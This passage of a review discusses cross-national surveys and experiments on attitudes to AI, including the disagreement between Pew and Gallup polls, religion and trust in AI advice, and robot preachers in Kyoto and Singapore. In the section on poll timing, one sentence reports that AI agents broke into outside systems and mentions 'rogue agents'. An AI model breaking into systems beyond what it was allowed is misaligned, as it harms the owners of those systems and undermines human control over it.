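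If Americans readily exploit machines and Japanese people do so much less, strong algorithm exploitation is not simply human nature. But comparing only two countries cannot show why they differ, because every other difference between them, from religion to wages, fits the result equally well. Henrich and colleagues could connect offers to markets and cooperative work only because they studied many societies that differed in both.

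Karpus and colleagues predict that if people behave on the road as they did in the games, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York. The games involved about 60 cents or 60 yen and a machine whose losses hurt nobody. But a New Yorker who forces a driverless taxi to brake may delay a passenger, and she could be more considerate if she sees someone in the back seat.

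## International surveys of attitudes to AI

Two polls from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reported that a median of 37 percent of adults across 37 countries are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 41 percent are equally concerned and excited. Israel is the only country where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned. Five days later, Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, with more people having positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them.

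### Why the two polls disagree

The choice of countries can't be the main reason Gallup's and Pew's results seem to conflict. Gallup's list includes China and Vietnam, where people are very optimistic, and Pew's does not, but at least nine countries are in both polls: Bangladesh, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Colombia, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Singapore. In each of them, Gallup found more positive than negative feeling, while Pew did not find more excitement than concern.

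The questions differed much more. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes how Gallup wrote its questions. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) gives the averages in the last row of the table.

| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | Yes or no to each of several feelings |
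| Positive side | Excited | Curious, happy or excited |
| Negative side | Concerned | Worried, sad or angry |
| Who was asked | All adults in the sample | Adults who had heard of AI |
| Result | 37% more concerned, 41% equally both (medians) | 72% with a positive feeling, 41% with a negative one (averages) |

Gallup's respondents could report several feelings at once. The averages of 72 and 41 percent total 113 percent, so at least 13 percent of respondents must have had both positive and negative feelings. In some countries the overlap was much larger. Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano* reports that 67 percent of Dutch adults who know about AI are worried. Since positive feelings were more common there than negative ones, more than 67 percent must have had a positive feeling, and more than a third must have had both.

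The Gallup and Pew polls can both be right. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 20 are excited and not worried, 40 are equally curious and worried, 30 are curious but mostly worried, and 10 are only worried. Gallup would count 90 people with a positive feeling and 80 with a negative one. Pew would probably count 20 as more excited, 40 as equally both, and 40 as more concerned.

Curiosity accounts for much of the positive feeling toward AI in Gallup's total. A median of 64 percent said they were curious, 39 percent happy and 34 percent excited. People can be curious about something they would rather not have in their lives, so counting curiosity as positive makes the public look more favorable to AI than a question about excitement does.

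Gallup first tried a forced choice in late 2025, asking 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom whether AI made them feel "more hopeful or more worried". Many refused to choose, including an Indian woman who was 70 percent hopeful and 30 percent worried. Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup then switched to separate questions. Pew's middle option also lets people express mixed feelings, but a person who is 70 percent hopeful still has to decide whether that split is close enough to equal.

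The interviews also showed that people mostly think of chatbots when they hear "AI", and that an abstract definition confused them. Gallup therefore defined AI by what chatbots and similar tools do, such as writing text and creating images, and named some of these tools. Its results are better evidence of attitudes to such tools than of attitudes to driverless cars or programs that decide on parole.

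In some countries, leaving out people who had never heard of AI excludes most of the population. In Malawi, only 12 percent of adults know that AI exists, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). In a sample of 1,000, that leaves about 120 people to answer the questions about feelings. The margin of error for their answers is about nine percentage points, compared with the 2.2 to 4.9 points that Gallup gives for its national samples. These respondents are also an unusually well-informed minority.

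Even within Gallup's poll, optimism varies with the question. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 countries, most adults who know about AI expect it to improve their daily lives, but in only 18 countries do most expect it to benefit their country. In China, 93 percent gave the positive answer to both questions, while in the United States only 36 percent thought AI would help the country. Optimism also does not imply trust, since a median of only 36 percent said they trusted the accuracy of AI's answers a lot or completely.

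Pew interviewed people between February 8 and May 13, 2026, except in the United States, where it ran one survey in February and another in late June. Its figures therefore cannot show how people reacted in July, when companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems. A start-up adviser whom Cave interviewed thought reports about rogue agents were raising concern in Singapore, but this is one person's impression.

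Concern had been growing in some countries even before the disclosures. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose by nine percentage points in Sweden and eight in Poland. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, it rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. These changes are more informative than the change in the worldwide median. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reported a median of 34 percent for 2025, but that year's survey covered only 25 countries, so part of the rise to 37 percent could come from adding new ones.

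### Jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery

The International Social Survey Program asked about particular uses of AI instead of AI in general. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analyzed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. On average, about 60 percent were worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. Respondents also rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. Bautista and colleagues counted ratings from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable. By that measure, 57 percent were uncomfortable with the car and about half with the operation.

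Attitudes within a country often varied from one use of AI to another. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and less comfortable with driverless cars, but close to average on surgery. People in Japan and South Korea were comparatively comfortable with both driverless cars and surgery. Filipinos were the most negative on all three questions.

Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in answers, but some national averages were still far apart. The proportion of people worried about jobs ranged from 43 percent in Finland to 82 percent in the Philippines.

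Part of this range may come from the timing of the interviews. The first were held in late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT, and the last in early 2026, when hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Finland is 17 points below the average. A two-year difference in interview dates could produce a gap that large if Finnish opinion can change as quickly as Swedish opinion did between Pew's last two surveys. Researchers using the data to compare cultures should compare countries with similar interview dates or adjust for the date.

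Results from the Philippines show how much the wording matters. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and Filipinos were among those less likely to predict fewer jobs, but in the other survey they worried the most about AI taking jobs. People can worry about something they don't consider likely or haven't tried to predict, especially if losing a job would be a disaster for their family. Pew also let people answer that they were not sure.

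### Income, awareness and habits of answering

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) analyzes 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries separately. The table gives the medians.

| Answer | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure about jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
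| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |

People in middle-income countries are less likely to predict job losses partly because more of them are unsure. But this explains only a little of the gap. Among people who gave a definite answer, roughly 55 / 78 ≈ 71 percent in high-income countries and 36 / 66 ≈ 55 percent in middle-income countries predicted fewer jobs. The gap shrinks from 19 to about 16 points. (Dividing one median by another gives only an approximation.)

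National income is more closely related to people's predictions about AI's effects on jobs and inequality than to their general feelings about AI. South Koreans are among the most likely to expect AI to reduce jobs and increase inequality, but 61 percent are equally concerned and excited about AI, and 21 percent are mainly excited.

Awareness of AI and concern about it are both higher in high-income countries. Within many countries, however, people who have heard more about AI are more optimistic. In Germany, 26 percent of those who have heard a lot about AI are more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those who have heard little or nothing. Inferring from the national figures that learning about AI makes people worry would therefore be an ecological fallacy.

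The German figures can be used to estimate how much awareness contributes to the gap in concern between rich and poorer countries. If a share *a* of a population has heard a lot about AI, and everyone feels as Germans with the same awareness do, then

share more concerned = 0.26a + 0.41(1 − a).

Under the German pattern, concern would be 33.5 percent in the median high-income country, where awareness is 50 percent, and about 37 percent in the median middle-income country, where awareness is 27 percent. So differences in awareness should make high-income countries about three points less concerned, but they are nine points more concerned. If the German pattern is typical, something else must explain the gap, such as the kinds of jobs people have or what they hear about AI in the news.

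Gallup found a similar contrast for AI use. Rich Western countries combine high use with high worry, which Gallup calls the paradox of the "worried West", but within almost every country the heaviest users were the least anxious. Among Americans, 68 percent of daily users were worried, compared with 80 percent of less frequent users and 74 percent of those who had never tried AI. People who are less worried to begin with may use AI more, so these figures do not show that using it reassures people.

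People's opinions of a country may explain much of their disagreement about whether to trust it to regulate AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in 12 countries whether they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Among Peruvians, 57 percent of those who viewed China favorably trusted it to do so, compared with 26 percent of those who viewed it unfavorably.

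National gaps may also come from response style, a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question's content, such as saying yes, choosing the ends of a scale or staying near the middle.

In a poll like Gallup's, a habit of saying yes raises the totals for both positive and negative feelings. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people have positive feelings and 40 percent negative ones, and then a tenth of people, chosen at random, say yes to every question. The positive share becomes 0.9 × 60 + 10 = 64 percent and the negative share 0.9 × 40 + 10 = 46 percent, so the positive lead falls only from 20 to 18 points. Comparing countries by this lead is therefore safer than comparing, for example, the share of people in each who say they are happy about AI.

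A preference for middle answers could raise the share of people who tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited, so it is hard to know how many of the 61 percent of South Koreans who gave that answer are really ambivalent. It could also make Japanese and South Korean respondents look more comfortable with driverless cars, since someone who answers 4 instead of 3 no longer counts as uncomfortable. Researchers could check this by comparing the shares of people who chose 7 or more. If the Japanese are really more comfortable, their share should be higher on this measure too.

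A habit of choosing high numbers doesn't explain the results from the Philippines. Filipinos were the least comfortable with both cars and surgery, and this habit would have made them look more comfortable, because 10 is the comfortable end of those scales. A habit of choosing extreme numbers could still explain the results.

### Which jobs people fear giving to AI

People's general worry about AI poorly predicts which decisions they would let it make. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes research in which Americans broadly accepted using AI to identify criminal suspects but strongly opposed using it to watch crowds at protests or polling places. The same technology can do both, so people seem to care about how it is used and whose rights it affects.

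In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues tested a theory of why people fear AI in some jobs more than others. The theory is that people compare the psychological traits a job requires with the traits they think AI could have, and are more afraid when the match is worse. The researchers surveyed 500 people in each country about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

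A hypothetical example with one trait shows how this could produce differences between countries. Suppose people in country F think a care worker needs 90 points of warmth out of 100, and people in country G think 60 are enough. If both think AI could reach 50, it falls short by 40 points in F and by 10 in G, so people in F should fear AI care workers more. But if people in F think AI could reach 80 and people in G still think 50, it falls short by 10 points in both countries, and the two groups should be about equally afraid. To predict a country's fears, researchers have to know both what its people expect of the job and what they think AI can do.

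The data supported the theory. People were more afraid of AI in a job when they saw a worse match between AI and the job, and the same comparison helped predict how fear of AI in each job differed between countries. Unlike a ranking of countries by general concern, the theory can explain why a country readily accepts AI in one job but not in another.

The evidence is correlational, however. People may say that an AI judge could never be fair because they already fear it. An experiment could test the direction of cause by giving different people descriptions of AI judges that vary in fairness. Schenk's Swiss study similarly varied an AI judge's consistency and empathy, and both made the judge more acceptable.

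### Risks and benefits in Britain and the Gulf

*Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI* (Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, March 2026) compared 316 people in the United Kingdom with 323 Arabs in the Gulf states. A commercial online panel recruited them in late 2023. Participants rated the risks, positive changes and ethical concerns of four uses of AI, which combined high or low automation with high or low criticality, meaning how serious a failure would be.

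The researchers then tested whether expected benefits weaken the link between risk and ethical concern. In simplified form, their model is

concern = a + b × risk + c × benefit + d × (risk × benefit).

In both groups, people who saw more risk had more ethical concerns, and benefits weakened this link when a failure would be serious. In a hypothetical case, one more point of risk might raise concern by 0.5 when the benefit is 1 but by only 0.2 when it is 4. Rahman and colleagues describe the differences between the two groups as modest.

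This comparison concerns relationships rather than average scores, so it requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts. Participants also had to have some familiarity with AI, so lack of awareness could not produce a gap between the groups, as it might in a general population survey. But this requirement and the absence of people over 60 may partly explain why the groups were similar.

### Choosing among ethical principles

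People tend to rate all ethical principles highly when asked about each one separately, since few would call fairness or privacy unimportant. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, avoided this with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features. The experiment included 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia and covered medical, financial and educational uses of AI.

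The choices show how much each principle matters compared with the others. In the usual model, each option has a value V, which is the sum of the weights of its features, and

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B))).

Suppose privacy has a weight of 0.8 and sustainability 0.2. If system A offers only privacy and system B only sustainability, the difference is 0.6, and about 65 percent of people will choose A. A habit of giving high ratings has no effect here, because choosing one system means rejecting the other.

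Carroll and colleagues measured how much people cared about 11 principles that an earlier review had found in 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Overall, people cared most about privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, and relatively little about sustainability and solidarity. These priorities partly match the guidelines, where transparency and justice are the most common principles and solidarity is the least common. But privacy is only the fifth most common, also behind responsibility and avoiding harm.

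Preferences also differed between countries and uses, which led Carroll and colleagues to doubt that one global set of guidelines would suit everyone. But the sample averages only about 207 people per country, so small differences between countries are uncertain.

Participants in the experiment also differed widely. Carroll and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their patterns of choices. The largest group, with 47 percent of participants, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. They call this group ethically disengaged and take the result as a reason for regulation, since consumers who don't care about ethical design will not reward companies for it.

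Part of this group may be people who clicked without reading, since they would also show no clear preferences. However, the group's preference for responsibility suggests that at least some members were paying attention. If only the other 53 percent had clear preferences, most of the evidence on how countries rank the principles comes from about 110 people per country.

### Control over AI or connection with it

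In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents about their ideal AI, which surveys of fear and acceptance do not measure. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents considered it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected with it. They were also more likely to want AI that could influence people.

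Ge and colleagues explain cultural differences in what people want from AI with two models of the self. In the independent model, people see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to shape them, so they may want AI to be a tool that follows instructions. In the interdependent model, people see themselves as part of a network of relationships in which influence goes both ways, so they may be comfortable with AI that makes suggestions or has needs of its own.

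The difference could affect the design of a home assistant that notices its owner is staying up too late. An owner who wants control might prefer it to do nothing until asked, while one who wants connection might like a reminder to go to bed. A general survey question about concern or excitement would not distinguish these two people, who could be equally enthusiastic about AI.

Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Their African American respondents resembled the European Americans in some ways and the Chinese in others, which is a reason not to treat all Americans as having one culture. An assistant designed for the average American could suit many Americans poorly.

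## Religious belief and acceptance of AI decisions

A study can correctly show whether more religious people judge AI decisions differently from their less religious neighbors and still easily be wrong about whether more religious countries differ from less religious ones.

### Belief in God and good values

In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether it is necessary to believe in God to be moral and have good values. The share who said yes ranged from 10 percent in Sweden to 99 percent in Indonesia. The table compares the answers in seven countries with the share who said in a separate 2024 survey that they believe in God.

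| Country | Belief in God is necessary to be moral | Believe in God |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 99% | 100% |
| India | 85% | 97% |
| Brazil | 74% | 98% |
| South Korea | 47% | 47% |
| United States | 31% | 78% |
| Poland | 16% | 83% |
| Sweden | 10% | 33% |

Across all 25 countries, the two percentages correlate at about 0.82. But many believers think people without faith can be good, as the Polish figures show. The link also exists within countries. In Hungary, two-thirds of adults who say religion is very important to them think belief is necessary to be moral, compared with 19 percent of other adults.

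Between 2022 and 2025, the view became less common in 11 countries, including Germany, where the share of people who held it fell from 37 to 21 percent. In the United States, the share fell from 57 percent in 2007 to 31 percent in 2025. The view became more common only in India and Indonesia. In India, the share rose from 70 percent in 2013 to 79 percent in 2019 and 85 percent in 2025. In Indonesia, it had little room to rise, since at least 96 percent had held the view in every survey since 2007.

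Someone who thinks that good values require belief in God might conclude that an AI system, which has no faith, cannot have good values and so should not decide who gets parole. This is only a hypothesis, because Pew asked about people, not machines. Respondents may think of an AI adviser as something like a reference book, which can be useful without being moral.

Religious believers may care more about a verdict's content than its source. In the three experiments of *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, people's acceptance of an AI's verdict depended partly on whether it fit their own moral and political values, regardless of their general attitude toward AI. A believer might therefore accept a verdict that agrees with her religion, even from a machine that has no religion.

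### Thinking about God before taking advice

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) found across eight experiments with 2,462 participants that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to rely on AI recommendations. The choices included movies, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice.

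The effect has not replicated well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five original online experiments and found no significant effect in any of them. FORRT's replication database lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five (*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*). If about half of all participants choose the AI's recommendation, a correlation of 0.03 means a difference of three percentage points between people who thought about God and people who didn't. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why their results differed from the originals.

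In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested that the effect could depend on whether participants followed the instructions and what they thought of AI beforehand. The role of following instructions is hard to test fairly, because people who write sincerely about God when asked are probably more religious than people who don't. If researchers keep only the sincere writers and compare them with everyone in the other group, they are no longer comparing groups formed at random.

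Prompts about God can affect behavior in other settings. *Thinking about God encourages prosociality* (2023) reports experiments with 4,753 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in the Middle East, Fiji and the United States. Participants who thought about their god before sharing money with strangers gave 11 percent more. The failed replications are therefore evidence against an effect on acceptance of AI advice, but not against effects of such prompts in general.

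*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, a preprint, tested the proposed mechanism in two studies in Japan. The first had 168 participants, and the second had 120 Christians and Shintoists. Participants wrote about God or about their daily activities, then evaluated AI-generated art and made investment decisions. Thinking about God made them feel smaller, the first step in the mechanism, but did not change how imperfect they thought humans were or how they felt about AI.

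The preprint attributes this to a Japanese view of the divine as close to people rather than far above them. But Moore and colleagues found no effect on AI preferences either, so there may be no cultural difference to explain. The Japanese samples were also small. The second study split 120 people evenly between two tasks, which gives a standard error of about 2/√120 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations for the difference, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

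### Asking a chatbot and fearing AI

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They recruited both samples online and balanced them by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. The more often people prayed and attended services, the more often they asked a chatbot for moral advice, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. People's own ratings of how religious they were also correlated with how often they asked, at 0.21 and 0.27.

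Age, education, income, social status and politics explain little of the link between religious practice and advice seeking. With both measured on seven-point scales, each extra point of practice went with 0.32 more points of advice seeking in one survey and 0.36 in the other. Controlling for these factors lowered both figures to 0.30. The controls did not include trust in institutions, however, and someone who trusts clergy, doctors and courts may also be quicker to trust a technology company's product.

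Zheng and colleagues found that religious people mostly ask chatbots more because they ask everyone more. They measured how often people sought moral advice from 13 other sources, none of them religious. In the first survey, each extra point of religious practice went with 0.256 more points on this measure, and each of those points with 0.882 more points of asking a chatbot. This route accounts for

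0.256 × 0.882 ≈ 0.23

of the total association of 0.32. In the second survey it accounted for 0.16 of 0.36.

Response style could explain some of this. The questions about prayer, other advice and chatbot advice all used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", so a habit of choosing high frequencies would raise all three. The correlations were weaker for self-rated religiosity, which had a different scale, and that fits this explanation. But they did not disappear, so the habit probably doesn't explain the whole result.

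People can also ask for advice without accepting it. The surveys' closest measure of acceptance was whether respondents agreed that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters. In the first survey, people who were more religious agreed more, even with the controls. In the second, the association fell from 0.16 to 0.07 with the controls and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The evidence that religious Americans consult chatbots more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they trust them more.

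*God or the Machine?* (2026) seems to point in the opposite direction. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, those who were more religious saw AI as a greater threat. The study suggests that moral objections to interfering with nature may be one reason.

The two sets of results can both be right. A churchgoer may worry about AI's effects on society and refuse to listen to a robot preacher, but still ask a chatbot whether to forgive her sister. The American samples also differ. *God or the Machine?* compared more and less religious believers, while about a quarter of Zheng and colleagues' participants were atheists or agnostics.

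Studies of students also link religiosity to both fear of AI and trust in it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites research in which strongly religious Polish students were more likely to fear AI. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* describes results in which more religious people expressed more trust in it.

Religiosity can also be linked to opposite views in different groups. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), more religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning AI that has experiences of its own, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage it. In the Moral Machine, by contrast, more and less religious people both favored sparing humans over pets, but to different degrees.

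Most of this evidence concerns Christians and people with no religion. Zheng and colleagues' two samples together included eight Muslims, seven Hindus and six Buddhists, far too few to compare. *From Locus of Control to Fear*, a study of young Arab adults, notes that researchers still know little about which factors are associated with negative attitudes to AI in Arab countries.

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* found that, in a mostly Muslim group of employees, those with more exposure to AI were less religious (a correlation of −0.24). In a separate experiment, 1,400 people with varied beliefs read about advances in either AI or other sciences, and reading about AI lowered religious conviction more. If contact with AI weakens faith, even slightly, religiosity and attitudes to AI could be correlated even if faith has no effect on how people judge machines.

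### Moral concern for robots in Japan and the United States

Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, provide the clearest comparison of religious belief in two countries, though they studied views on how people should treat robots, not whether to accept a robot's decisions. They asked 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people to rate how unacceptable it was to mistreat a robot in 13 situations, such as shooting at it with a pellet gun or mocking its drawing.

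Three-quarters of the Japanese participants said they were not religious, so Ikari and colleagues asked about supernatural beliefs instead of relying on religious labels. They also measured anthropocentrism and animism, two values that religions may encourage. Anthropocentrism is the view that humans are the center of the world and matter most. Animism here means treating objects as if they had life, a soul or a mind. The table gives the change in concern for robots, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each belief or value. The estimates control for age, gender, education, empathy and experience with robots.

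| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animism | −0.07 | 0.19 |

Religious belief was associated with less concern about robots in the United States and more in Japan, but both effects were very small, and neither was significant once the researchers accounted for the two values. How often people visited a church, temple or shrine made no significant difference in either country. Religious belief was more strongly correlated with animism, one of the two values, in Japan (0.55) than in the United States (0.24).

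Ikari and colleagues found that more animistic Japanese people cared more about robots, but that the average level of animism was the same in both countries. A higher level of animism in Japan therefore cannot explain why Japanese participants were more concerned about robots overall, which complicates the popular idea that animism explains Japanese attitudes to robots. However, the researchers left out questions about divinity in nature because these were too specific to Shinto, so they may have missed the kind of animism in which the countries differ.

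Ikari and colleagues call anthropocentrism the main driver of the difference between the countries. Their own figures suggest that it plays a small part. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism, and at the American rate of −0.22 this lowers concern for robots by about

0.34 × 0.22 ≈ 0.07.

The gap between the countries was 0.52, so anthropocentrism accounts for about a seventh of it. At the much lower Japanese rate, it would account for less.

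### Religious people and religious countries

The same data show that comparing country averages can mislead. Americans scored about one standard deviation higher than Japanese people on religious belief and half a standard deviation lower on concern for robots. Within each country, however, the link between stronger religious belief and less concern for robots was weak among Americans and did not hold among Japanese people.

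In data from larger sets of countries, religion is also hard to separate from other national differences. Karataş and Cutright supported their experiments with data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisors, which are programs that manage people's investments. But using a robo-advisor also depends on having money to invest and on which services banks offer, and both vary between countries along with religion. Moore and colleagues did not retest this part of the research.

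With a few dozen countries, it is very hard to separate the effect of religion on attitudes to AI from the effects of wealth and democracy. The eight countries where most people told Pew that morality requires belief in God are Indonesia, Kenya, India, South Africa, Nigeria, Turkey, Brazil and Mexico. All are middle-income countries, where Pew found less concern about AI than in high-income ones. People in religious countries might worry less about AI because of their religion, although Chileans who are more religious worry more. The countries also differ in how much people have heard about AI and in how democratic they are. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) used representative surveys from 47 countries and found more negative attitudes to AI in more democratic ones. Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia are all strongly democratic, and few people there think morality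 requires belief in God.

An experiment could test whether people object to AI decisions because machines have no faith. Researchers could ask people in Indonesia, India, Poland and Sweden whether belief in God is necessary to be moral, and then have them judge a parole decision. A random third would read that a religious official made the decision, a third that an atheist official did, and a third that an AI system did. If lack of faith is the reason for the objection, those who think belief is necessary should object to the atheist about as much as to the AI system. If they object only to the AI system, the reason must be something else, such as a doubt that it can feel.

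## AI as preacher, confessor and spiritual adviser

Clergy do several jobs that a machine could take over separately, and believers may accept it in some but not others. Clergy explain scripture, write and give sermons, answer questions of religious law (such as whether a food is permitted), comfort people, hear confessions and perform rituals. A believer can check an AI's explanation of a passage against the text. But in Catholic teaching only a priest can absolve someone in confession, so absolution from an AI would be invalid.

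The experiments are mostly about sermons. None of the studies below covers rulings on religious law, which are a large part of what many Jews and Muslims ask of a rabbi or a mufti.

### Robot preachers in Kyoto and Singapore

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, compared machine and human preachers in three studies.

| | Kyoto | Singapore | United States |
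|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 398 visitors to a Buddhist temple | 239 visitors to a Taoist temple | 274 Christians online |
| What decided the preacher | Which hall visitors went to | Chance, for each day | Chance, for each person |
| Sermon | Different for robot and human | Same words | Same text |
| Measure of commitment | Giving away some of 1,000 yen | Giving away some of 5 Singapore dollars, and two other measures | Imagined commitment, from 1 to 10 |
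| Result | 68% gave after the robot, 80% after a human | Gifts about 27% smaller after the robot | 5.41 for an AI author, 6.41 for a human |

The Kyoto study took place at Kodaiji, a temple more than 400 years old that has had a robot preacher called Mindar since 2019. Mindar looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy and gives a 25-minute sermon with light and sound effects. Human preachers gave sermons without effects in the building next door. The researchers paid people leaving either building 1,000 yen (about eight dollars) to complete a survey and let them donate any part of it to the temple. They excluded 24 visitors who had come specifically to see Mindar. A smaller share of visitors donated after hearing the robot than after hearing a human, but the share who gave the full amount did not differ significantly.

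This is the weakest of the three studies as evidence of cause, because visitors were not assigned to a preacher at random. Only 39 percent of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the human preachers' listeners. After controlling for religious beliefs and earlier gifts to the temple, the odds of giving were still 0.56 times as high after the robot, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.93. But the researchers could not control for every reason why someone might choose one hall over the other. (Their figures on earlier gifts also conflict. They report that 64 percent of all participants had already donated, but only 26 and 44 percent in the two groups. They probably swapped donors and non-donors in one place, which would not affect the estimate for the robot.)

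At a temple in Singapore, a robot preached on some days and a human on others, both reciting the same two chapters of the Tao Te Ching, the central Taoist text. Visitors who heard the robot gave less money and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple or pass on the sermon's message. The regression estimate implies that roughly 19 percent agreed to hand out flyers after hearing the robot, compared with 31 percent after hearing the human.

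Chance decided the preacher here, so the causal claim is stronger. However, the researchers randomized days, and the study lasted only two weeks. They analyzed the visitors as if each had been assigned separately, although people who come on the same day may be alike. If 5 percent of the variation in their behavior came from differences between days, then with about 17 visitors a day the standard errors would grow by a factor of

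√(1 + 16 × 0.05) ≈ 1.34.

The test statistic for donations would fall from 4.0 to 3.0, still well above the usual threshold of about 2. The statistic for flyers would fall from 2.1 to about 1.6, and the one for passing on the message from 2.0 to about 1.5, so those two results are fragile.

The American participants all read the same short sermon on God's power, written by Jackson. Half were told that a preacher wrote it and half that an AI program did. They then imagined hearing the sermon in their own place of worship and rated statements such as "I would feel committed to my church". Because the label was assigned at random, the one-point difference is good evidence that it matters. But people may be wrong about how they would feel in church, and the experiment predates the release of ChatGPT, when a sermon by an AI was a much stranger idea.

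No study had a group that heard no sermon, so the robot may have weakened people's commitment, which is the claim in the paper's title, or the human may have strengthened it while the robot had no effect. The difference matters if a temple has no priest and is choosing between a robot and no sermon, but not if it is choosing between a robot and a priest.

### Whether a preacher has to believe

Jackson and colleagues explain the results with a theory that Henrich proposed in 2009. Someone who says a blue mushroom is safe to eat is more convincing if he eats it himself, because eating it would harm him if he were lying. Similarly, a priest who fasts or stays celibate shows that he believes what he preaches, which helps others believe it. A robot has no beliefs and gives up nothing, so its sermons should inspire less commitment even if every word is right.

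Visitors to a temple in Singapore rated the robot preacher 1.15 points below the human preacher on a five-point credibility scale, and they rated the temple itself 0.80 points lower on days when it used the robot. According to the supplement to *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, the gap between the preachers was smaller among visitors who thought robots could think and feel (0.84 points) than among those who didn't (1.48 points). American participants rated the AI author as having much less of a mind than the human author, and this difference statistically accounted for the AI's lower credibility.

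The studies test only half of the theory, though. They measured credibility by asking whether the preacher was a good role model and believed the sermon's message, but not whether the preacher had given anything up. People's doubt that a robot believes in the Tao is also unsurprising. To show that this doubt causes the lower commitment, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same.

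The Kyoto results fit the theory less well. Among visitors who found human preachers very credible, the odds of giving were 0.23 times as high after the robot's sermon as after a human's. Among those who found human preachers less credible, the robot made little difference. The effect did not depend on how credible visitors found Mindar. This suggests that giving fell more because visitors lost a credible human preacher than because they found the robot unconvincing.

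Poor delivery could explain the results from both temples, since a robot may speak and move awkwardly. The American participants read the same text on a screen, so delivery can't explain their result. Likability is harder to rule out, because the Americans found the AI author much less likable than the human. In the statistical model, lower likability accounted for a loss of 1.04 points of commitment, compared with 1.72 for lower credibility.

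If novelty had any effect, it seems to have helped the machines. When the statistical model held mind, credibility and likability constant, participants reported 1.20 points *more* commitment after the AI's sermon. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed the novelty, but they did not measure it. A robot could also distract people who have never seen one preach. A study of worshippers who hear one every week would help to separate these effects.

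Visitors might also have given less because a robot makes a temple look rich or its monks look lazy. In an online check, 100 people read about Kodaiji, and about half of them also read about Mindar. The two groups gave similar ratings of the temple's wealth and how hard its monks work. But these people had never worshipped there, and groups of about 50 may be too small to detect a modest difference.

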